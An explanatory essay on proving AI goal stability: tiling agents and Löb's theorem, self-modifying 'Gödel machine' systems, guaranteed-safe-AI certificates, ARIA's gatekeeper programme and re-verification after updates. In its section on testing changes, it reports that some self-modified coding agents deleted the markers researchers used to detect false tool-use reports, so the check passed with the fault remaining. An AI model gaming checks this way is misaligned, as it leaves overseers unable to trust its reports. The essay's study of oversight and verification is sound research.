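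Later in 2013, Fallenstein proved that a chain of weaker and weaker systems can continue forever. There is an infinite sequence of sound systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., numbered downwards this time, in which each trusts the next about one important class of statements, those of the form "for every time t, X holds at t", where a computer could check each case. For example, X could be "the AI has not destroyed the world" if a computer can simulate the environment. An agent using such a sequence could justify any number of rewrites.

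Goals about total utility concern an infinite future, so Fallenstein and Soares fit them into this form by *discounting*, which gives later utility less weight. Suppose the utility at each time step is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, all later steps together can add at most 1/1,024 to the total. Comparing two infinite futures then reduces to statements about finite stretches of time, each with a known limit on what later steps can add.

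Another remedy, *model polymorphism*, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only about a subset of its goals. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI summer workshop, explains that such an agent trusts its copies to make safe decisions in the future but not to make the decision it faces now.

That post also describes ordinary situations in which these agents behave badly. Suppose an AI proves a theorem and, because it is short of memory, records the theorem in an external notebook. A week later it reads the entry and knows that it must have proved the theorem. But because of Löb's theorem, it can't conclude that the recorded theorem is true, so it would have to prove it again. The logician Nik Weaver suggested letting the AI act on "φ is provable" as if it were φ, without believing φ. This solves the notebook problem, but not the original one.

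An agent with a strict safety requirement may also choose to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe later. Agents that use an endless chain of systems avoid this by continually replacing themselves with slightly different successors. This is a strange way to stay stable, because the AI would have to modify itself every time it examined its own code.

### The procrastination paradox

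Giving an agent more trust in its successors creates a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone or something to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. At each step, the agent can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

The agent considers waiting. At the next step, it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it can wait. It repeats this argument at every step and never presses the button.

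Each version of the agent relies on the next to press the button, so none of them does. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this problem because it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. Any remedy for the obstacle has to let an agent trust its successor without letting it delay forever.

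The paradox depends on a goal with no deadline. If each step of delay reduced the value of pressing the button by 1 per cent, waiting one step would be worth at most 99 per cent as much as pressing it now, and the argument for waiting would fail. But an AI that discounted everything at that rate would give almost no weight to the distant future, and few people would want such an AI to be responsible for the whole future.

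The need for someone to do the checking also appears in a dispute about copies. The workshop post asks whether an AI should be able to take an action because it has seen an exact copy of itself choose that action in the same situation, which would save a lot of calculation. A commenter replied that anyone able to predict the AI reliably could then tell it, "You are about to do X." The AI would reason that it only does safe things, so X must be safe, and would do X, whatever X was. The author then added the requirement that the copy must have decided without imitating anyone.

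### From proof to probability

Real AI systems rarely prove anything about the world, so a useful theory would have to cover agents that are uncertain. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's survey of this research, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The institute studied proofs because they were the best formal model it had of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor. The usual theory of rational choice was little help because an agent that compares plans by their expected utility must work out what it will do in each later situation, which the Vingean principle rules out.

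Christiano proposed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents it as a fundamentally new approach to the problem created by Löb's theorem. If P(φ) is the probability that the system assigns to φ, the central rule is:

> if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Whenever the system's probability for a sentence φ lies between a and b, the system is certain that it does. This rule lets the system know its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, and that imprecision keeps it consistent. Consider a sentence S that means "P(S) is less than 0.5". If P(S) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that and therefore of S, so P(S) would be 1. If P(S) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0. P(S) must therefore be exactly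 0.5, and the system can't be sure whether P(S) is below 0.5.

Researchers differ in how hopeful they are about probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles. Soares and Fallenstein report that many related obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Both can be right, because escaping Löb's theorem does not guarantee a working agent. Christiano's system, for example, has almost the same procrastination paradox as the systems based on proof.

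The table compares the main proposals. It follows the workshop post, except that the answers for the finite chain come from its construction.

| Proposal | Unlimited self-modification? | Avoids the procrastination paradox? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite chain starting at T₇ | No, seven changes | Yes, it can wait at most seven times | Every change uses up a level |
| Herreshoff's original endless chain ("Marcello's waterfall") | Yes | No | The agent must modify itself at every step |
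| Modified endless chain ("consistency waterfall") | Yes | Yes | The agent must modify itself at every step |
| Model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | The agent trusts copies about only some of its goals |
| Christiano's probabilistic logic | Unknown when the post appeared | No | No proof that an agent using it tiles |

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contains MIRI's most important later result about logical uncertainty, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves the probabilities over time. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements, with prices set so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm eventually assigns accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it gives its future probabilities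 more weight than its current ones.

This is close to what a self-improving AI needs, but it concerns beliefs, not actions. An AI can expect its successor to know more without any assurance that the successor will use that knowledge for the same goal. The guarantees also hold in the long run, with no indication of how soon the algorithm will be reliable about a particular question, so they can't show that it will be reliable by the time someone has to decide whether to launch.

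### What the theorems covered

The agents in these theorems have little in common with any AI in use. Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes one observation and takes one action, each from a finite list. It has a definition, in the language of set theory, of the expected utility of every action after every observation, and this definition contains essentially its whole model of the world. Someone has to write the definition, though no one has to calculate the utilities. The agent can also prove how its successor's choices will affect expected utility and that the successor's default policy is good enough.

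Under those assumptions, the agent can use a suitable chain of proof systems to justify minor changes that leave its overall design intact. Fallenstein and Soares wrote that a fully satisfying solution remained an open problem.

The work came closest to real software in 2015, when Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a limited form of trust in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They assumed that certain very large infinite sets exist and extended the method to model polymorphism. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) includes one external and two internal reviews of their paper. MIRI commented on the reviews, saying that it had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover and that Kumar, as a major contributor to HOL, was relatively well placed to do follow-up work.

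HOL4 is a real theorem prover, but it isn't an AI that pursues goals in the world. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of goal stability for a trained neural network, or even a definition of "pursues G" precise enough to make such a proof possible.

### How MIRI changed course

MIRI began to move towards machine learning in 2016. Taylor et al. (2016) surveyed eight research areas for learning systems, including ways to avoid harmful behaviour when the stated objective does not quite match what the designers want. Avoiding such harm is a different goal from proving that an AI will preserve its objective perfectly.

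In 2018 the institute announced new research that it would mostly keep private, and in 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, mainly, it said, because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous AI. The theorems had not ruled out goal stability, but they had not produced a method that developers could apply to the systems then in use, which were improving quickly.

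Abram Demski, a mathematician, continued the research after leaving MIRI. The LessWrong page *Tiling Agents*, which collects posts on the subject, includes his announcement that he was leaving and looking for funding, and later work on tiling with logical inductors. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport studies agents that maximise expected utility and no longer have to prove that each action meets a criterion. It looks in particular at versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

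A standard puzzle shows why that matters for goal stability. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950 on average. After seeing heads, an agent that cares only about the money it can still gain will refuse to pay. If such an agent expects the game, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand so that it will pay. An updateless agent would already pay, so it has no reason to change itself in this situation.

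The agent in this puzzle wants to change because of how it makes decisions. It would want to even if it trusted its successor completely, so Löb's theorem plays no part. A theory of goal stability has to remove such reasons to change, as well as allow the agent to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which it can do this, though still for idealised agents.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

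Developers of self-improving programs have meanwhile replaced proof with testing. A prominent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proof requirement, because in practice most changes cannot be proved to help. Their program is a coding agent made up of a fixed language model and surrounding code that the agent can edit. In each round, the system takes an agent from an archive, lets it change its own code, and scores the result on programming tasks. Working versions go into the archive and can be modified in later rounds. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

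Wu and colleagues went further towards a guarantee with their Statistical Gödel Machine, also in 2025. It accepts a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement at a chosen level of confidence, and it takes the permitted error for each test from a fixed total. One of its tests relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its true value. Suppose the old and new versions both attempt n independently chosen tasks, with scores between 0 and 1, and the developers will tolerate a probability δ of accepting a version that is no better. They can accept the new version if its average improvement is more than

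> √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

For δ = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, the new version must score about 0.118 higher. With 10,000 tasks, 0.037 is enough.

Löb's theorem does not prevent such a test, because the program never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But the developers get a much weaker conclusion. As with Yudkowsky's barrel, they learn only that the new version probably does better on tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. The test does not show what the program would do with new powers or in a new setting. It also measures only scores, which a program can raise without sharing its designers' goals.

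Zhang and colleagues saw this happen on a small scale. They set their system to reduce how often agents falsely reported having used software tools. Some versions removed the markers that the researchers' code used to detect these false reports, so the check passed although the fault remained. The researchers noticed because they could read the changes and compare them with earlier versions.

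## What does a certificate for one deployment prove, and when does it expire?

Repeated certification limits the harm an AI can do in one use, without addressing its goals. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system with such a guarantee *guaranteed safe*. Its developers don't have to understand how it works inside, as long as they can show what its actions will do in the world.

### What the definition asks for

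The definition sets a condition for each component of the guarantee:

- The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, ideally after public deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative result. This can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that gets closer to the true limit the longer it runs.
- The world model includes every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possible outcomes and not too few.

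How hard this is depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Computer scientists already have precise definitions for nearly all of this. Another example is an AI that designs geoengineering schemes. Its specification, that the climate stays stable and the ecosystem healthy, is still in ordinary language, and someone would have to turn it into mathematics before anyone could prove that a scheme meets it.

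Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on beliefs about the world, usually unstated ones. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate modelling is possible. This last reply is weaker than the others, because an AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only the course of events it has chosen, while a safety proof has to cover every course that events might take.

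### Which levels count as a guarantee

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rate the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
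| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
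| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A level 7 search would eventually cover everything, but a developer who stops it after a week doesn't know how much it has missed. At level 8, the developer can calculate this with a formula. Level 10 is less of an advance than it looks, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof that nobody could read. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme,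 uses the same framework but also accepts level 7.

The paper sorts approaches to world models and specifications into those that qualify, those that might, and those that don't. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. If the world model is a black-box simulator, even a flawless level 10 proof applies only to the simulator. Developers can still mix levels within one system, such as by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

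The top level of the world-model scale uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Such a specification can't include requirements about passengers or patients, since almost any action would hurt them in some possible world.

The top of the specification scale comes close to the Friendly AI ideal and has the same problem as coherent extrapolated volition, which is that nobody has written the definition. Even if somebody did, the two approaches would still differ, because specifications in this framework have a maximum score and the utility function of a sovereign AI need not have one. A system that reaches the maximum has no reason to seek more.

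Most certificates avoid the problem by staying near level 3, but this is possible only while the use is narrow, and broader uses require higher levels. A rule for a warehouse robot can be written in terms of speed and distance, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to trace advice to its consequences. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

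### A certificate for a water tank

A small example shows everything that goes into a certificate. A water company wants to keep the level in a tank close to a target. Let x be the deviation from the target in metres, measured once a minute, and let x' be the deviation a minute later. The controller works the valves so that a fifth of the deviation disappears each minute. Changes in demand, which nobody can predict, also move the level by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The world model is therefore:

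> x' = 0.8x + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1

The specification requires |x| ≤ 1 at every measurement, because beyond one metre the tank overflows or the pump runs dry. The model allows any sequence of values for w within the limits, including the worst one, and assigns no probabilities to them.

The certificate is the set of deviations with |x| ≤ 0.5. Anyone can check it in three steps:

1. The tank starts inside the set.
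2. A tank inside the set stays inside. If |x| ≤ 0.5, then |x'| ≤ 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.
3. Everything in the set is safe, because 0.5 is less than 1.

By induction, the deviation never exceeds half a metre. The Friendly AI researchers wanted the same kind of argument for an AI's successors. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here, because people check the argument from outside and the controller never has to rely on a proof system.

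Finding the set takes slightly more work than checking it. The tank stays inside a set |x| ≤ r if 0.8r + 0.1 ≤ r, so r must be at least 0.5. For a complicated system, finding a set is far harder than checking one. Dalrymple's thesis therefore proposes that powerful AI systems search for certificates and that a simple, formally verified program checks them, so that nobody has to trust the AI that did the searching. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann describes using neural networks as certificates for systems where nobody could write a suitable formula by hand.

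The proof about the tank takes one line, but it rests on all of the following assumptions:

- **Starting point.** The deviation is at most 0.5 metres when the controller takes over.
- **Response.** The controller, valves and tank together leave no more than 80 per cent of the deviation after each minute, anywhere in the set. A valve that sticks, or is too small, breaks this assumption.
- **Disturbance.** Nothing else moves the deviation by more than 0.1 metres in a minute. "Nothing else" includes storms, leaks, saboteurs and an operator who changes the target.
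- **Measurement.** The sensor is accurate, or its errors are small enough to count as part of w.
- **Timing.** The controller acts every minute without fail, and the level does not leave the safe range and return between two measurements.
- **Implementation.** The program running at the tank is the one that the equation describes, nobody has altered it, and its rounding errors also fit within w.
- **Specification.** One metre is the right limit, and the level is all that matters. The certificate would allow the tank to hold poisoned water.
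- **Logic.** The rules of arithmetic and inference are sound, and whoever checked the proof applied them correctly.

Only the last of these is about the mathematics. Engineers have to establish the others by inspection, measurement and judgement.

The limit on w may be the hardest to defend, since a burst main can exceed any figure that a planner writes down. The developers could instead treat w as random. Suppose that it is independent from one minute to the next, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, but with no upper limit. No certificate can now rule out a violation altogether, but one can still limit its probability. Consider x². On average, each minute multiplies it by 0.64 and adds 0.0001, so its expected rise is never more than 0.0001. If the tank starts exactly on target, a standard inequality for quantities of this kind gives:

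> Pr(|x| > 1 at some point in the first N minutes) ≤ N / 10,000

The limit is one in a thousand for ten minutes. It reaches 100 per cent after 10,000 minutes, about a week, and is then useless. The true probability is far lower, and a better certificate would show that, but the developers can claim only what they have proved. Researchers are developing more general methods of this kind. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on such certificates for more complicated specifications.

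### When the certificate expires

In the first version of the tank problem, the proof has no end date. But valves wear out and towns grow, so an assumption that was true at installation may become false. Operators can therefore limit the proof to a fixed period, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. If the system has not passed verification again by the end of that period, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode, even if nobody has found a fault.

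A short horizon can also make a proof possible where there would otherwise be none. Suppose that demand during a heatwave can move the level by 0.3 metres a minute. A set that keeps the tank inside would now need r to be at least 1.5, which is outside the safe range, so no unlimited certificate exists. But a tank that starts within 0.5 metres of its target can deviate by at most:

| After | Largest possible deviation |
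|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| 2 minutes | 0.86 |
| 3 minutes | 0.988 |
| 4 minutes | about 1.09, which is unsafe |

The company can certify the tank for three minutes. If the deviation is back within 0.5 metres by the end, it can issue another three-minute certificate. If not, the controller has to hand over to a safe mode that works even at a deviation of 0.988 metres, so the certificate has to cover the handover too. Shutting every valve would work if the valves close and less than about a centimetre of rain gets in. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which need a trustworthy backup system because switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous.

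A system's effects can continue after it stops operating. A warehouse robot deployed for thirty days might stack boxes badly on the last day, and the boxes might fall on someone a week later. If the specification counts only violations within the thirty days, the robot still meets it. The definition of guaranteed safe AI rules this out by requiring a model of all relevant future effects, but the developers then have to model a longer period than the one in which the robot works. A short deployment therefore reduces the modelling work by less than its length suggests. The reduction would be smallest for an AI that could write software or persuade people, since code and beliefs last.

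Expiry also depends on the operators being able to stop the system. They can almost certainly stop a tank controller, but Yudkowsky told designers not to assume this of an AI much more capable than its operators. A finite horizon can protect people from such an AI only if the developers have separately shown that it can't, or won't, prevent its own shutdown.

### From scaffolding to gatekeepers

Some of the ideas behind guaranteed safe AI are nearly as old as MIRI's work on tiling. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), Steve Omohundro, later one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed developing powerful AI in stages. Developers would begin with heavily restricted systems that they could prove safe, then use those to help design and verify less restricted ones. He compared this to the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself. Each system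 would still need a proof before it ran, but that proof would not have to cover every system that came afterwards.

The software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple published the Open Agency Architecture on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. It proposed that people and AI systems build a formal model of the world, agree on the outcomes they want, and develop and check a plan within the model before anyone carries it out. Dalrymple and colleagues also credit Eric Drexler's related approach to safe AI, in which separate parts of a system specify the problem, solve it and check the solution.

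Dalrymple then took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, which gave his Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. He published its first thesis in February 2024 and later revised it. The thesis replaced the single large model with a separate model for each application, each covering only the parts of the world relevant to that task.

The thesis centred on a *gatekeeper*, an AI whose job is to understand the consequences of what another AI does and keep it within agreed limits. Building one would take three kinds of work, each using existing frontier models. Some models would help experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for proofs that the probability of a violation is below a given limit. A training process would then turn a powerful general model into a controller that is easier to verify.

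The resulting guarantees would apply to one domain over a finite time horizon. If the main controller failed verification, a backup policy would take over, with weaker performance but stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Groups of stakeholders would decide how much risk was acceptable and use the proof to help them make a "go/no-go" decision about each new deployment.

Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside systems of this kind. He modelled the problem as a game between two developers, who can each take the mainstream route or a slower, guaranteed one. The outcome depends on how many years the guaranteed route takes and how much of AI's economic value people can enjoy in the meantime. Dalrymple thought that in 2024 people expected it to take roughly 30 years and yield roughly 3 per cent of the value,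 in which case neither developer wants to take it. If it takes 10 years and yields about 17 per cent, each developer would take it if it expected the other to.

The arithmetic behind the second case is simple. At the discount rate Dalrymple used, 5.33 per cent a year, the first ten years account for about 41 per cent of all future value. Developers on the safe route keep 17 per cent of that and everything afterwards:

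> 0.17 × 0.41 + 0.59 ≈ 0.66

The developers give up about a third of the total value in return for a lower chance of disaster. The model also requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is on the mainstream route. If the developers think it is unlikely enough, each is tempted to break the agreement. Better proofs could make the safe route quicker and more profitable, but they could do less to resolve disagreement about how likely a disaster is.

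### Why the programme turned to software

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had come to expect frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and verification.

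ARIA then dropped the next round of applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This weakened the case for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI placed behind it, and anyone who can download a dangerous model can run it without one.

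Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she calls timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely" and turns to making society harder to damage.

| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What people verify | How an AI behaves in a given application | Software, hardware and control systems that AI helps to build |
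| Kind of guarantee | Probability limits for one domain and a finite horizon | Machine-checked proofs about software first, with certified physical systems to follow |
| Who decides on use | Stakeholders, at each deployment | Whoever adopts the verified product, such as a company or regulator |
| First applications | Physical operations such as electricity grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
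| Route to wider safety | Agreement to run frontier AI only behind gatekeepers | Infrastructure that is harder to attack |

The main change is what the certificate covers. Under the first thesis, it would have covered an AI controlling a power grid, whereas under the second it may cover a firewall that an AI wrote to protect the grid, with the AI itself left uncertified. The firewall is much easier to certify because its behaviour already follows logical rules, and its world model needs to describe little more than the messages it can receive and the machine it runs on.

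Ammann hasn't given up the original aim entirely. She still wants to reach physical systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. She also points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them, a problem that received less attention in the first thesis.

### What researchers had demonstrated by late 2026

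Formal verification of software was well established before AI could help with it, but it was slow. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann says that verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. She also describes HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it.

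AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to produce verified code. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote code and proved it correct for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Early in 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the Lean proof checker, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that compressing a file, then decompressing it, always returns the original data.

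The largest result came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A proof checker can verify them, though nobody will read them.

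This work also gives some evidence about the verifier scale. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs with automatically generated inputs, which corresponds roughly to level 4 or 5. Claude used proof to find bugs that years of this testing had missed, as Dalrymple and colleagues would have predicted.

Google DeepMind has a similar system, AlphaProof Code, which proves that compiled code does what its specification requires, according to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026). By late 2026, AI could verify ordinary software on a scale that would have been unaffordable a few years earlier. But these proofs are about compression programs and other libraries, and they don't limit what the AI that wrote them might do in another setting.

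As proofs get easier to produce, people will need to spend more time on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann calls getting these right for a real system "genuinely hard". ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams under its current call must state their assumptions and the kind of attacker they have in mind. They work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks each verified system, which is a sensible check because an attacker who can't refute the theorem will look for a false assumption.

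Work in physical domains is less advanced. In April 2025, before the change of plan, the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with industrial partners to test its tools. ARIA's account of the programme in November 2026 describes work of this kind, but no gatekeeper that has completed a real deployment. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to open another round of applications before then.

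## What must be proved again after an update?

A certificate names a version of a system, a use, a world model and a specification, and any of these can change while the system is in service. Developers fix a bug or retrain a network, a town grows, or people demand more after an accident than they did before. The old proof may then no longer apply to the system that is running or the rule that people care about. Mathematically, there are three kinds of change, regardless of which changes the law says need a new assessment.

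| What changes | What it invalidates | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The version v, and with it the proof | Prove that the new version meets the old specification |
| Its surroundings | The world model M, and sometimes the use d | Measure again, correct M and repeat the proof for the same version |
| What people require | The specification S or the tolerated risk ε | Rewrite the requirement, add to M anything new that it mentions, and repeat the proof |

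A new requirement can cause the most work, because the world model may lack the variables needed to state it. For example, no one can state a rule against poisoned water in a model whose only variable is the water level.

Some changes leave the old certificate valid. The tank's rule was x' = 0.8x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, and its certificate was the set |x| ≤ 0.5. If a new reservoir halves the disturbance, or the company raises the safe limit from 1 metre to 1.2, the certificate still holds because it already covered a harder case. If the company lowers the limit to 0.4 metres, the certificate fails and no other proof can replace it, because eight minutes of the worst disturbance would push the level past 0.4. The company would have to change the controller.

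### The tank controller's update

Suppose the valves are wearing out, and the company installs a gentler controller that removes a tenth of the deviation each minute instead of a fifth. The rule becomes:

> x' = 0.9x + w, where |w| ≤ 0.1

The old set fails, because a tank at 0.5 can now move to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. The tank may still be safe, but the old argument no longer works. A new set |x| ≤ r needs 0.9r + 0.1 ≤ r, which holds when r is at least 1. The set |x| ≤ 1 therefore works, but it reaches the safe limit and leaves no margin.

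More generally, if the controller leaves a fraction a of the deviation and the disturbance is at most W, the smallest set that keeps the tank inside is:

> r = W / (1 − a)

W could double to 0.2 with the old controller before r reached 1. With the new one, any increase in W breaks the certificate, and so does a valve that leaves 91 per cent of the deviation instead of 90. The developers could safely count sensor and rounding errors as part of w before the update, but now they can do so only if the other disturbances are smaller than 0.1.

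The company could recover some margin by using a short horizon, because a tank that starts within 0.5 metres of its target can't deviate by more than about 0.83 metres in ten minutes. But it would then have to qualify again every ten minutes.

The new proof is one line of arithmetic, and the rest of the work is checking its assumptions. The company has to measure the response of the valves again and confirm that the tank is running the new program. The limit on the disturbance and the one-metre rule carry over.

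Even undoing the update requires a safety check first, because the gentler controller may leave the tank 0.9 metres off target, outside the starting states that the old certificate covers. The old controller would pass this check, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 is less than 1.

### What it cost to change seL4

Real proofs are much longer than the tank's. The effort they take is best documented for the seL4 kernel, though estimates of the original effort vary with what they include. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) puts it at around 11 person-years and adds that the seL4 team expected a similar new project to take 8. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, gives about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, at an estimated $350 a line, or nearly $3 million. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives a total of about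 22 person-years, and Ammann gives 27.

Later changes took less work to verify than the original system, but the work was still substantial. When the team added reply capabilities, which are permissions to answer a message, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). That is roughly a twelfth of the lower estimates for the whole original proof, for a single feature.

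How much must be proved again depends heavily on the size of the specification. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports a study of seL4 that found a quadratic relationship between the size of a property and the size of its proof. If that held exactly, a specification ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long. Splitting the longer specification into ten equal, independent parts would cut the total proof length by 90%, and a change to one part would require redoing only that part's proof. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* proposes small modules with narrow interfaces for this reason, with seL4 keeping the modules apart. The arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit because it leaves out the proof that the parts work together.

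seL4 also shows what happens when people want something new. Its original proofs ignore timing channels, and its developers at first thought that proving their absence was infeasible. When researchers later tried, the existing proofs ran to well over a million lines, none written with the new property in mind. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains that the specification would have to record which memory addresses each operation touches, so that operations which previously only read the kernel's state would now change it. The researchers put the new reasoning in a separate model to disturb the old proofs as little as possible.

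### Reusing old proofs

In a modular proof, each part of a program has its own specification, and the proof about one part relies only on the specifications of the others. If a programmer rewrites a part and it still meets its specification, only the proof about that part needs to be revisited. If the specification changes, the proofs about every part that relied on it may fail too. The tank's certificate relies on one such specification, that no more than 80 per cent of the deviation remains after a minute. The gentler controller violated it, but a replacement valve that meets it needs only a measurement, not a new proof.

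*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) applied this method to xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. AI agents wrote the proofs. Each function in the kernel has one file for its specification, one for its machine code, one for its proof and one that connects it to the functions it calls. Because the proofs are independent, a computer can check many of them at once.

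Developers can also prove that a new version gives the same output as the old one for every input. Everything they proved about the old outputs then applies to the new version. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses AI agents to search for a faster program and a proof of this kind. The method doesn't help when an update is supposed to change behaviour, as the tank's was. It also doesn't carry over a guarantee about timing, because two programs with identical outputs can take different amounts of time.

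An old proof can fail even when the program's behaviour hasn't changed. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rewrote small programs, confirmed with the Lean proof checker that the new versions gave the same results, and ran the old proofs on them unchanged. After structural changes, such as moving code into a helper function, about 4 per cent of the benchmark's hand-written proofs still passed. For proofs by three specialised AI provers, the figure was 13 to 27 per cent.

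Most of these failures were easy to repair. Changing a single name in the proof fixed 51 of the 54 hand-written proofs that were eligible for such a repair, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. But the programs behind the hand-written proofs were tiny, typically a single line, so the result is weak evidence about repairs in a large system.

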